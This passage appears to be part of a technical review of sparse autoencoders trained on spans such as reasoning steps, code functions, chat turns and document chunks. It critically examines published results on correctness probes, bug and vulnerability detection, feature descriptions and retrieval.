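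Some features distinguished steps in responses under 1,000 tokens from steps in responses over 8,000 tokens. A step in a long response usually comes later in the text, so these features may reflect position as much as style of reasoning.

### Averages over sentences and prompts

Averaging activations over a whole step makes the result depend less on the next word. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) averaged activations over each sentence for nine reasoning models and trained dictionaries of only 5 to 50 features. They assumed that each sentence has one to three functions and that a dictionary this small can't also represent incidental wording. Quality scores levelled off at 10 to 20 features overall, and the dictionaries they chose had 5 to 15.

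These features were unusually stable. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained one dictionary from five random starting points, 93.3% of the features matched between runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. But a dictionary of 15 features does little more than sort steps into broad types. It can be used to distinguish a calculation from a check, but not to identify which quantity the model is calculating.

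Venhoff and colleagues trained a separate steering vector for each category, using the base model (the version from before reasoning training). They did not steer with the SAE's own directions because a direction that explains much of the variance may not cause the behaviour. In their hybrid system, the base model writes the solution, and wherever the reasoning model would choose a different next token, the SAE selects a category from the reasoning model's activation and that category's vector steers the base model. The hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when they were trained to imitate another model's written reasoning.

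Controls on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs show that the categories matter. The full system closed about 77% of the gap on these pairs, compared with 20% to 28% when the categories were chosen at random. Random directions of the same size made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. The SAE therefore supplies useful information about which kind of step should come next. The gain also depends on the trained steering vectors and on the reasoning model, which still determines where to intervene. At those points the SAE reads a single token, although it was trained on sentence averages.

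Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, tried to map how features influence one another. They averaged the activations of GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, over question prompts and trained an SAE with 256 features, 13 of them active per prompt. For the 64 most frequent features they then fitted a graph without cycles, in which a weighted sum of other features predicts each feature's strength:

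$$C \approx CW$$

Here $C$ holds the codes of 300 prompts and $W$ the weights of the graph's edges. To test the graph, Meherab and colleagues set a well-connected feature to zero and calculated the change in its neighbours. On average, the change was 5.7 times as large as for a randomly chosen feature, with each ratio capped at 10.

This calculation uses only the fitted matrix $W$ and changes nothing in GPT-2. Many randomly chosen features have no outgoing edges and therefore no effect, so the comparison favours well-connected features almost by construction. Meherab and colleagues fitted and tested each graph on the same 300 prompts, and they list the linear model and the single layer among the study's limitations. The inputs were questions, not reasoning steps that a model had written. The edges show which features help predict each other across questions, but they don't provide a causal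 account of reasoning.

### Coding only what a step adds

Neither a delimiter's activation nor an average separates what is new in a step from what the problem and earlier steps already established. Suppose a solution has established that 12 eggs are left and continues, "She sells the 12 eggs at $2 each for $24." The number of eggs and the price are already known, so the step adds the decision to multiply them.

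Yang and colleagues train their step-level SAE to store only this addition. The encoder reads the context $C_k$ (the problem and the earlier steps) followed by the step $s_k$, and its last vector $h_k$ becomes the code:

$$f_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_k + b)$$

The decoder receives the context as well as the code and has to write the step again. If the step has $L$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, the loss is

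$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P\big(t_i \mid C_k, f_k, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\big) + \lambda\,\|f_k\|_1$$

The first term is low when the decoder gives each correct token a high probability, and the second is the usual L1 penalty. Storing the number 12 in the code would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, because the decoder can copy it from the context. During training, the decoder also receives the step's earlier tokens, so the code is most useful where those tokens do little to predict the next one, especially at the first word.

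A fixed $\lambda$ would need careful tuning, so training adjusts it automatically. After each window of training batches, a controller compares the average total strength $\bar S$ with a target $\tau$ and moves $\lambda$ up or down by 1%, within set limits:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\big[1 + 0.01\,\mathrm{sgn}(\bar S - \tau)\big]$$

The main experiments use a target of 10, which limits the sum of the strengths rather than the number of active features, and the codes are much less sparse than those of ordinary SAEs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 29% of the entries were active in the version built on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 16% in the one built on Llama-3.2-1B. Each code has as many entries as the underlying model's activations, 896 for Qwen and 2,048 for Llama, so a step has roughly 260 or 320 active features. If their strengths sum to the target, they average only 0.03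 to 0.04. Small random noise added during training makes such weak signals less reliable and further limits how much information the code can carry.

To test whether the code leaves out the background, Yang and colleagues encoded a step in one problem and decoded it in the context of another. Language-model judges rated the new text's independence from the original background at 4.9 or higher on a scale from 1 to 5. This is evidence that the code leaves out the background. However, the judges were told to give incoherent text a high score as long as it didn't repeat the background, so a decoder that wrote nonsense would also have passed.

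To study what the features represent, Yang and colleagues used Neuron to Graph, which collects the word patterns on which a feature fires and uses them to predict its activity elsewhere. At the main sparsity target, the predictions had F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.79 across two collections of mathematics problems and one of programming tasks. At a stricter target of 3, the scores fell to between 0.37 and 0.64. Yang and colleagues conclude that too tight a limit forces several concepts into one feature. The F1 score itself may explain part of the drop, because it is higher for frequent features even when the prediction is trivial. Always predicting "active" gives an F1 score of 0.45 for a feature active on 29% of steps.

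Gemini 3 Pro then gave the patterns short labels. In code, documentation and syntax made up more than 45% of the features. On GSM8K, the category "reasoning" covered 40% of the Llama version's features and 20% of the Qwen version's. Calculation and final answers were prominent among the rest. Two worked examples suggest that shared and step-specific features have different roles. Changing features that many steps share altered the phrasing of the decoded step, while exchanging features specific to two steps swapped their order of operations. Both edits act on the step-level SAE's decoder, not on the model that wrote the solution.

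### Predicting correctness from the code

Yang and colleagues trained small neural networks as probes on the codes. As baselines, they used the token-level SAE code of the step's last token, and all of the step's token codes combined by a small transformer. A naive baseline always predicted the most common answer or the average length. Correctness and logicality are measured as percent accuracy, and length error is measured in tokens. A first-word perplexity of 4 means the prediction is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

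| Input to the probe | Correctness, GSM8K | Correctness, MATH-500 | Logicality, MATH-500 | Length error, GSM8K | First-word perplexity, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 70.5 | 70.7 | 55.1 | 28.0 | 61.0 |
| Last token's code | 72.4 | 86.8 | 60.6 | 29.1 | 103.5 |
| Combined token codes | 74.4 | 86.9 | 67.4 | 25.8 | 61.6 |
| Step code, Qwen | 78.6 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Step code, Llama | 80.6 | 86.2 | 71.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
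| Dense vector $h_k$, Qwen | 72.3 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 22.7 | 16.8 |
| Dense vector $h_k$, Llama | 73.4 | 79.1 | 63.4 | 20.6 | 19.0 |

The step codes predict correctness on GSM8K four to six points better than the token codes do. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the combined token codes predict it slightly better. GPT-4o-mini labelled the MATH-500 steps, so the probes were predicting its labels, which may be wrong.

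The large differences in length and first word are weak evidence for the step code, because Yang and colleagues took the labels from steps that the decoder had regenerated from that code. The probe was therefore predicting properties of text that the code had helped to produce. The combined token codes may also be a weak baseline. A transformer that receives one code per token could in principle find the length by counting them, so an error of nearly 26 tokens suggests a problem with the aggregation. The comparison with the dense vector is more informative. The step code is calculated from that vector and can't contain information the vector lacks, so its better scores must mean that a probe can extract the same information more easily from the code.

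Yang and colleagues also used the correctness probe to choose among answers. They sampled 16 candidates for each problem and weighted each one's vote by its predicted probability of being correct. On the two small models, accuracy was higher than with an ordinary majority vote in all six tests, by 0.6 to 3.3 points. For example, the Llama model went from 16.6% to 19.4% on GSM8K. With two larger models, the Qwen-based probe helped in two of six tests. The gains were a single problem on AIME 2024 (from 86.7% to 90.0%) and 0.6 points on MATH-500.

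### Knowing a mistake before writing it

Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the probes, that language models already have at least partial knowledge of a step's correctness while generating it. Their experiment can't show this, because the encoder's input is the finished step. If a step contains "48 / 2 = 26", the encoder can detect the error once it has been written. The step's length and first word are also in that input, and the decoder needs both to reconstruct the step. Evidence of foreknowledge would have to come from activations that precede the step.

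It would also have to come from the model that writes the step. The encoder starts as a copy of Qwen or Llama, but further training changes it, and it learns from solutions by other authors, including GPT-4. The larger share of reasoning features in the Llama version therefore reflects how the two trained encoders divide up similar texts, not how Llama and Qwen reason. In the voting tests, the Qwen-based encoder could score a 32-billion-parameter model's solutions because it needs only their text. *HSRM* (2026) instead judges solutions from the generating model's own activations at step boundaries, without encoding the text again.

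Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested foreknowledge more closely in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They divided a reasoning model's solutions into passages that each end in an intermediate answer, and trained probes to predict whether that answer was correct from the model's activations at earlier points in the passage. The probes' best accuracy was 79%. Accuracy was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a passage, 10 points lower halfway through, and 5 points lower at 95%. So the activations contain some information about correctness before the model writes the answer. This may not be foreknowledge of a particular mistake, because a hard problem makes a wrong answer more likely from the start, and a passage that begins with "double-check" may return to an answer already in the text.

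Comparing probes with a classifier that uses only the text separates the two sources better. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, predicted whether Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters would get the final answer right. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes on the models' activations scored 0.81 at both sizes. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of backtracking sentences, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The activations added information, but the gain was smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance.

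They also tried to find the step that ruins a solution. From many points in each wrong solution, they sampled new continuations to estimate the chance $V_t$ of still reaching the right answer after step $t$. The failing step is the first one after which this chance never again exceeds 10%:

$$t_{\text{fail}} = \min\Big\{t : \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'} \le 0.1\Big\}$$

This definition differs from marking each step right or wrong, since a model can make an error and later correct it. Among the 8-billion-parameter model's solutions with a failing step partway through, the probe for final answers rated 81% as at least 50% likely to be correct. A rule that guesses a late step from the solution's length was hard to beat at finding the failing step itself. In the smaller model, a probe trained to find this step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs, but an average of five such probes beat it under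 one of two training settings.

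## Decomposing whole functions in program code

A function is a named piece of a program that takes inputs and usually returns a result. As a unit to decompose, it has two advantages over a sentence or a reasoning step. A parser, the software that works out a program's grammatical structure, finds exactly where a function starts and ends, so researchers don't have to choose a delimiter. They can also find out what a function does by running it, whereas deciding whether a paragraph is sarcastic requires a reader's judgement.

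Even with exact boundaries, a function may not be self-contained. Functions can be nested, so that the same tokens belong to two spans, and they can call each other. If `bar` only calls `foo` and returns the result, whether `bar` adds or multiplies depends on the code of `foo`, which may be in another file.

### Addition and errors in Claude 3 Sonnet

The early evidence comes from token-level features. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for functions that add numbers. It was active on the name `bar` when the code defined `bar` as addition, but not when it defined `bar` as multiplication. When `bar` only called another function, the feature was active if that function added but not if it multiplied. It was also active at the end of definitions that implement addition, where the model could represent a summary of the whole function. A function that adds by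 calling Python's built-in `sum` would be a harder test because it contains no plus sign.

The feature was among the ten with the largest estimated effect on the output when the model had to execute code with an addition function. When the researchers forced the feature to be active on code without addition, the model responded as if the code called for addition.

Another feature responded to errors in code. It was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero and invalid inputs, but not on typos in English prose. Forcing it to a high value on correct code made the model invent an error message. Forcing it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug. With a slightly different prompt, the model rewrote the code correctly, although this result depended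 on the prompt's details.

Most of these errors would make a program fail visibly, and some of the feature's top examples contain names that reveal the error, like `thisFunctionCrashes` and `notAValidPythonModule`. The evidence doesn't cover functions that run without failing but return the wrong number. Templeton and colleagues did not claim that the feature covers all errors, and suspected that many features represent different kinds of error. These experiments are more than two years old and concern a few selected features in a model several generations behind current models. They show that a token-level dictionary can contain features related to a function's behaviour, but not that an encoding of the whole function would describe that behaviour.

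### Three short functions

The following function counts how many values exceed a limit:

```python
def count_over(values, limit):
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > limit:
            count += 1
    return count
```

This one computes the same result with different names and a different structure:

```python
def f(a, k):
    return sum(k < x for x in a)
```

Changing only `>` to `>=` in the first function changes what it computes. For the values 3, 5 and 8 and a limit of 5, the original loop and the one-line function both return 1, while the altered loop returns 2.

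A feature for "counts values strictly above a limit" should be equally strong on the original loop and the one-line function, and inactive or much weaker on the altered loop. A broader feature for "counts values that meet a condition" should be equally strong on all three. A feature for surface form would group the two loops, because they share every name and all but one operator. A feature's description therefore has to be precise enough to determine which functions should activate the feature.

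Averaging can shrink the effect of a single operator, just as it shrinks that of a "not" in a sentence, which makes the narrow feature hard to learn. The one-line function differs from the original loop at nearly every token, so its average is likely to be further from the original's than the altered loop's is. A description of behaviour should place the one-line function closer to the original.

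Using the last token's activation avoids this dilution, but works only if the model has passed information about the choice of operator to that position.

### Bug labels for whole functions

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) labels each whole function as buggy or patched. It applies existing token-level SAEs for two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, to three collections of 488, 90 and 162 bugs. Each bug comes with the faulty function and its repaired version. The paper assigns one activation vector to each function but doesn't specify how it combines the tokens.

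To choose features, the researchers calculated how much each one changed between the two versions, averaged over the $N$ training pairs:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|f_j(\text{buggy}_i) - f_j(\text{patched}_i)\big|$$

A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then predicted the label from the features with the largest $\Delta_j$. Because $\Delta_j$ uses the absolute value, a feature that rises in half of the repairs and falls in the other half can score as high as one that always falls, although only the second is a consistent sign of a bug.

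The best F1 scores were 0.89 on 90 recent bugs from GitHub, 0.76 on 488 bugs from older projects and 0.67 on 162 artificial bugs. Melo and colleagues report that their method beat fine-tuned versions of GraphCodeBERT and two ModernBERT models. However, half of the functions are buggy, so always answering "buggy" also gives an F1 score of 0.67. The score of 0.89 comes from a test set of only about 36 functions.

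In one of Melo and colleagues' examples, which resembles the altered loop, a function builds a database address and adds a slash even when no database name follows. The repair moves the slash inside a condition. A GPT-2 feature was strong around the operations that join pieces of the address, but the repaired function also joins them, so the feature could simply mark joining operations. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may rely on superficial patterns. They cite work in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights produced features that looked about as interpretable as those from trained models.

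Whether a function has a bug also depends on what it is meant to do, and Melo and colleagues' classifier receives the function without that information. The version with `>=` is a bug only if the function is meant to exclude values equal to the limit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B short Python problems, each with a description and three test cases, and ran the model's solutions to label them correct or incorrect. But they read the SAE features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Those features can reflect the model's estimate of the problem's difficulty, but not an error in a finished function.

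Their best feature for predicting incorrect solutions had an F1 score of 0.821, and they suggest using it as an alarm for developers. The model solved only 29.9% of the problems, though. At that rate, an alarm that always goes off has a precision of 0.701 and an F1 score of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.701 \times 1}{0.701 + 1} \approx 0.824$$

so the feature does no better. A measure that doesn't depend on the failure rate gives a similar picture. The feature ranked a random incorrect case above a random correct one about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

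Steering with a different feature, which was more often active before correct solutions, fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. That is about three programs fixed and four broken per 100 problems. When Tahimic and Cheng removed this feature's direction from the model's weights, 83.6% of the correct solutions failed, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. Without the direction, the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all. This suggests that the model needs the direction to write code, a much broader role than telling correct code from incorrect code.

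### A dictionary trained on one vector per sample

Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, come closest to a function-level dictionary. To detect security vulnerabilities, they trained SAEs on one vector per code sample: the activation at the last token, the only position from which the model can attend to the whole sample. Two of their datasets, BigVul and PrimeVul, contain C and C++ samples about the size of a function, averaging 41 and 57 lines. The third, PreciseBugs, contains much longer files in many languages. When a file was too long, they cut it to a 4,096-token window around the annotated bug or fix, so the last token can fall in the middle of a function.

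Their loss adds a classification term to the usual two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda S + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$$

Here $h$ is the last token's activation and $S$ is a smooth estimate of the share of active features. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the error of a linear classifier that predicts from the sparse code whether the sample is vulnerable. The last term pushes the dictionary toward features that help with this prediction, even if they contribute little to reconstruction.

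Because vulnerable samples are rare in the test sets, Shan and colleagues mainly use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The first two columns below use CodeLlama-7B and the third uses Llama-3.1-8B. For the last row, the researchers instead just prompted Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025.

| Method | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
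|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.207 | 0.122 | −0.009 |
| Linear probe | 0.388 | 0.153 | −0.017 |
| SAE trained without labels | 0.626 | 0.179 | 0.070 |
| SAE trained with labels | 0.787 | 0.238 | 0.118 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.183 | 0.143 | 0.028 |

The result for the SAE trained without labels is the most relevant to a general dictionary of functions. This SAE beats the linear probe in all three columns, so the sparse code seems to make the information easier to use. When the SAE is trained with labels, its encoder and the classifier together form a neural network with one hidden layer, and some of the further gain may come from training that network on the task. Comparing it with a network of the same size trained without the reconstruction and sparsity terms would test this.

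The scores are much lower outside BigVul. On PrimeVul, with two of the four language models, about 18% of the samples the method flagged were vulnerable, and it found just under a third of the vulnerable samples.

Pooling across tokens did worse than using only the last token. Shan and colleagues report that mean pooling diluted the signs of a vulnerability, while max pooling picked up strong but irrelevant features and scored near zero on PreciseBugs. They also found that about 220 features, less than 1% of the dictionary, were enough for 95% of the best performance. They chose these features because they were active on vulnerable samples and not on safe ones, so the set gives little information about what else a function does.

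No published study appears to have trained a dictionary on function-level vectors to describe what functions do in general. The results for Claude 3 Sonnet and for Java bugs are at the token level, so they don't provide this kind of description.

### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Code allows stricter tests of such a dictionary than prose does, because researchers can change a function's form and check that its behaviour stays the same. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, did this for 14 embedding models, though without an SAE. They started with 100 short programs in each of C++, Java and Python. GPT-5.4 rewrote them in five ways: changing data and declarations, rewriting loops and branches, restructuring helper functions, inserting code with no effect, and changing names and layout. The researchers kept a rewrite only if it passed 100 tests and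 a second language model confirmed the change, and they inspected a fifth of the rewrites by hand. This left 4,500 pairs. For a program $p$ and its rewrite $p'$ with embeddings $e(p)$ and $e(p')$, they measured

$$\text{shift} = 100 \times \big(1 - \cos(e(p), e(p'))\big)$$

Rewriting loops and branches generally moved the embeddings least. Changes to names and layout moved them more in all 14 models, whether the edit affected a small, medium or large share of the program. Inserting useless code and restructuring helper functions often had the largest effects. An SAE trained on these embeddings would therefore have to represent much variation unrelated to the program's behaviour.

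Embedding models differ in how strongly their embeddings reflect what a program does and who wrote it. Sun and colleagues used several models to search for programs that solved the same problem as a query program in another language, and separately for other programs by the same author. The better a model was at the first task, the worse it tended to be at the second, with a correlation of −0.932. CodeR found a solution to the same problem among its top ten results for 99.6% of queries, and a program by the same author for 48.1%. For Llama-Embed-8B, the figures were 14.2% and 97.3%. A dictionary learned from Llama-Embed-8B's embeddings might therefore contain many features for programmers' habits.

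Small shifts in a program's embedding after a rewrite aren't enough to show that a model represents behaviour. A model that gave every program the same embedding would have no shift at all. E5-Base's embeddings shifted less than CodeR's for every kind and size of rewrite, yet E5-Base found a solution to the same problem for only 14.7% of queries. These shifts need to be compared with those from edits that alter behaviour, such as changing `>` to `>=`, which Sun and colleagues did not test.

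For a dictionary, the two kinds of edit give two numbers per feature. Let $p'$ be an equivalent rewrite of $p$ and $p''$ an altered version that no longer fits the feature's description:

$$E_i = \text{mean}\,\big|f_i(p) - f_i(p')\big|, \qquad A_i = \text{mean}\,\big|f_i(p) - f_i(p'')\big|$$

A feature for behaviour should have a small $E_i$ and a large $A_i$, even when the rewrites change much more text than the alterations do. Renaming variables is the mildest test of whether $E_i$ is small, and the one-line counting function is a stricter one. The feature should activate on each $p$, because a feature that never activates also has an $E_i$ of zero.

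Researchers can tell which group each pair belongs in by running the functions. If a feature is described as "returns the list in ascending order", a program can check whether a function fits that description on thousands of inputs, without a language model as judge. Researchers can also write or generate many functions that fit the description and count how many fail to activate the feature, which is harder for abstract features in prose.

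The inputs must be chosen carefully. For the values 3 and 8 and a limit of 5, all three counting functions return 1, so the altered loop would seem equivalent if no test included a value equal to the limit. Passing 100 tests is good evidence of equivalence but doesn't prove it. Some properties, such as running time or a security flaw that only a malicious input exposes, also don't appear in the returned value.

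Researchers can also test an encoder on a function `bar` that calls `foo`, by editing `foo` to multiply instead of add and leaving the text of `bar` unchanged. An encoder that reads only `bar` must produce the same features after the edit, even though the behaviour of `bar` has changed. An encoder that reads the whole file could detect the change, but its features for `bar` might then include features of neighbouring functions that `bar` never calls. Researchers can check for this by also editing one of those functions, which should not change the features for the behaviour of `bar`.

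## Do span features describe and sort texts better than simpler methods?

Researchers can check what a function does by running it, but they can't test a chatbot's reply or a passage of prose that way, so they check whether a text's features help someone describe the text, find it again or categorize it. Span-level dictionaries do better than token-level ones on some of these tasks and worse on others, and the comparisons often leave out methods that need no dictionary.

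### Telling texts apart and describing them

Der and colleagues compared five lists of feature descriptions for each of 2,000 assistant turns that their SAEs had not seen in training. One list came from the turn-averaged SAE. The token-level and nested SAEs each produced two, one pooled by sum and one by maximum.

In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read one list and had to pick the matching turn from a set of ten, with the other nine chosen at random. For the remaining tests, Claude first summarized each turn in 24 fields, such as domain, tone, certainty and intended audience. A judge model then read the summary and two of the lists, and chose the list that described the turn more completely. In another version, it ranked all five lists at once. The check in the last column below did not use a judge model.

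| Feature list | Right turn picked from ten | Pairwise comparisons won | Average rank (1 is best) | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Token-level, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Token-level, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

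Token-level features are better for telling turns apart, while turn-averaged features are better for describing them. One turn, a short comparison of apples and oranges, helps explain why. A single feature for apples would nearly be enough to pick this turn out of ten random ones, and maximum pooling brings out rare details like this, while averaging shrinks them. But Claude's summary of the turn never mentions apples, because the prompt ruled out quoting or paraphrasing the text. Its topic field refers to "two common fruits", and most of the other fields cover things like sentence structure and attitude toward the reader. A feature for short factual comparisons would fit several of these fields, while a feature for apples would barely fit one.

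Both tests favour features that capture broad properties persisting through a turn. The 24 fields, which Claude also designed, mostly cover such properties. If the summary had listed the turn's specific claims, the token-level features would probably have done better. Which test is more relevant depends on the task. Broad properties are useful for studying how a chatbot usually talks to its users, but someone looking for the one reply that names a certain chemical needs the details.

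The 87.9% is also an average over comparisons with four other lists, including the max-pooled nested list, which lost almost every time. Against the max-pooled token features, the turn-averaged features won 79.7% of the time. When the judge ranked all five lists together, it put the turn-averaged list first for only 44% of turns.

None of these tests includes a description made without an SAE. A list of each turn's rarest words might do well at matching. The obvious alternative is to have a language model read the turn and list its properties, which is how Claude produced the summaries that serve as the answer key. If the aim is only to describe the text, these results give no reason to prefer SAE features to such a list. The features would be worth the trouble if they revealed something about the model's processing that a reader of the text could not see.

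### How much depends on the judge

Developers often prefill a language model's answer, writing the first few words themselves, to get the model to answer in a fixed format. Der and colleagues found that prefill cut the turn-averaged features' average win rate from 83.1% to 49.1% when Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, but raised it from 62.7% to 82.7% when the judge was Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

They conclude that Sonnet with prefill was judging almost at random. This is plausible, because the opponents included the nested list that lost nearly every comparison in the main test. Even without that setting, the win rate ranges from 62.7% to 83.1%, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. The main experiment reports 87.9% for nominally the same setting that gave 83.1% here, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

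The embedding check removes the judge. An embedding model turns every summary field and every feature description into a vector. For a field with vector $s$, the score is the average cosine similarity with the $k$ closest descriptions $e_1, \dots, e_k$:

$$c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos(s, e_j)$$

The check supports the judge's first choice, because the turn-averaged features came first for every $k$ tested, from 1 to 5. However, the $k = 3$ scores in the table are close together. The check does not support the rest of the judge's ranking. The max-pooled token features fell from second in the pairwise test to last here, while the summed nested features rose from fourth to second.

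It also depends on language models, because Claude wrote both the summaries and the feature descriptions. The prompt for describing a turn-averaged feature showed Claude whole turns with one strength each, while the prompt for a token-level feature showed it texts with the most active tokens marked. As a result, many token-level descriptions mention words or punctuation. If a feature is active throughout sarcastic replies but Claude describes it as responding to exclamation marks, the description will match the "tone" field poorly. Some of the turn-averaged SAE's advantage could come from this difference in descriptions.

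Der and colleagues also compared the SAEs without using summaries. They told the language model to answer questions in one way, such as flattering the user, and then in the opposite way. They ranked each SAE's features by how much stronger they were in the first set of replies. Both SAEs had relevant features on their lists. For flattery, the turn-averaged list included a feature for compliments and praise, and the token-level list included one for encouraging and validating phrases. Both lists also contained noise. When they told the model to make up facts, the highest-ranked turn-averaged feature was for declining to predict uncertain events, which is nearly the opposite.

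Der and colleagues inspected these lists by eye and did not measure how reliably the features detect flattery in new replies. A simpler method finds a direction for flattery from the same data, without a dictionary, by subtracting the average activation of one set of replies from that of the other. The dictionary may have an advantage because it can divide flattery into several features and contains features for traits nobody thought to look for.

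### How many features stand for a concept

Wang and colleagues used the same prompts, based on whole passages, for all their dictionaries. Their census covered 1,000 random features from each dictionary, and the judge model was not given the name of the SAE each feature came from.

A feature counts as high-level if the passages that activate it most strongly share a concept and not just wording or format. High-level features made up 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's sample, 17.2% of the ordinary BatchTopK SAE's and 16.8% of the temporal SAE's. With samples of this size, the 95% intervals are about 32% to 38% for Mean-Chunk and 15% to 20% for BatchTopK, so the choice of sampled features can't explain the difference. The temporal SAE's contrastive training did not raise the share above BatchTopK's.

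The census counts all features equally, although some contribute much more to the codes than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measure the dominance of feature $i$ on an input $x$ as its share of the total strength:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

In an evaluation of hundreds of token-level SAEs, the ten most frequent features made up 7.8% of the total strength on an input in the median SAE, and more than 30% in some. The dominant features were also less interpretable and more often near-duplicates. If span-level dictionaries have the same problem, the strongest features of a passage will be high-level less often than features drawn at random from the dictionary.

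A separate score measures how well descriptions predict activity. A language model described each of 1,000 features, and a judge received the description with four passages that activated the feature and four that did not. If $r^+$ is the share of active passages that the judge matched to the description and $r^-$ the share of inactive ones that it rejected, the feature's score is

$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

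A description scores 0 if it is so vague that it fits all eight passages, and 0.86 if it fits the four active passages and one inactive passage. Wang and colleagues report that Cross-Chunk, the SAE that predicts the neighbouring passage, scored higher than both token-level SAEs.

The passages were all 128 tokens long, a length included in the chunk-level SAEs' training. The prompt also instructed the describing model to treat each passage as a single unit and not search for a trigger word. This is a sensible test of whether features can serve as labels for passages, but it puts token-level features at a disadvantage. A feature that responds to the word "wait" would get a description of the topics in which the word occurred, and would score badly even though "the word 'wait'" describes it exactly.

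Two further measures ignore descriptions. Persistence lift compares how often a feature is active in both of two adjacent chunks from one document with how often this happens in chunks from different documents:

$$\text{lift} = P(\text{both active} \mid \text{same document}) - P(\text{both active} \mid \text{different documents})$$

Cross-Chunk had the highest average lift, as its training would suggest. Lift also tends to be higher for common features. Suppose a feature for tax law is active in every chunk of 1% of documents and nowhere else. Its lift is 0.01 minus 0.0001, or just under 0.01. If a feature for program code follows the same pattern in 30% of documents, its lift is 0.30 minus 0.09, or 0.21. A high average can therefore come from features that sort documents into a few large classes.

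Dictionary use measures how evenly the total strength is spread over the $N$ features that are active at least some of the time. If $p_f$ is the share of feature $f$, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\exp\Big(-\sum_f p_f \log p_f\Big)$$

Evenness of feature use is 100% when all features contribute equally. Cross-Chunk reached 32.5%, more than five times the figure for BatchTopK. Even use has a practical benefit, because it is hard to tell what distinguishes one passage from another when the same few features always dominate their codes. But features without any clear meaning could be used just as evenly.

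### Finding passages with few words in common

For a test of retrieval, Wang and colleagues took two chunks from the same document, used one as the query, and hid the other among 748 chunks of equal length from other documents. They kept only pairs with little shared vocabulary, measured by the Jaccard overlap. For the sets of distinct words $U$ and $V$ in the two chunks, this is

$$J = \frac{|U \cap V|}{|U \cup V|}$$

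and it could be at most 0.1. Two chunks with 60 distinct words each, for instance, could share no more than ten. A search succeeded if the hidden chunk was among the five whose codes were most similar to the query's. Random guessing would succeed 0.7% of the time.

Cross-Chunk succeeded for 77.0% of queries, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level dictionaries. In one example about volcanic activity, the two chunks shared no content words. Here, as in training, Cross-Chunk can use an author's style or a document's format as well as the subject.

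The word-matching baseline is unlikely to do well here, because the researchers selected pairs that share few words. Jaccard overlap also gives "the" as much weight as "magma". A stronger baseline would be BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare words. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* uses it as a baseline for SAE-based search, along with neural methods such as SPLADE that learn each word's weight.

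Wang and colleagues also plot a baseline that compares the language model's averaged activations directly, without an SAE. They give no number for it in the text, and the advantage they claim is over token-level SAEs. This baseline doesn't fully isolate the effect of the dictionary either, because Cross-Chunk learned from a billion tokens what tends to carry over between passages, while the raw averages involve no such training. A fairer baseline would be the dense network used as the reference for Cross-Chunk's reconstruction score, because it learned the same task. Searching with its predictions would show how much of the gain comes from the task alone.

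A dedicated embedding model would also be a strong alternative, because its developers trained it for search. Kang and colleagues found that sparse codes of such embeddings did worse in search than the embeddings themselves. An ordinary embedding is therefore the better first choice for people who only want to find related passages.

### Sorting papers by field

Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression to classify scientific papers by field from their codes, using 1,024 papers from each of eight fields, and tested it on papers from 2023 or later. With Cross-Chunk's codes, it assigned 82.9% of the test papers to the right field, the highest accuracy among the dictionaries. Random guessing would give 12.5%. Cross-Chunk also had the highest average accuracy when the classifier was trained on only 1 to 256 labelled papers per field.

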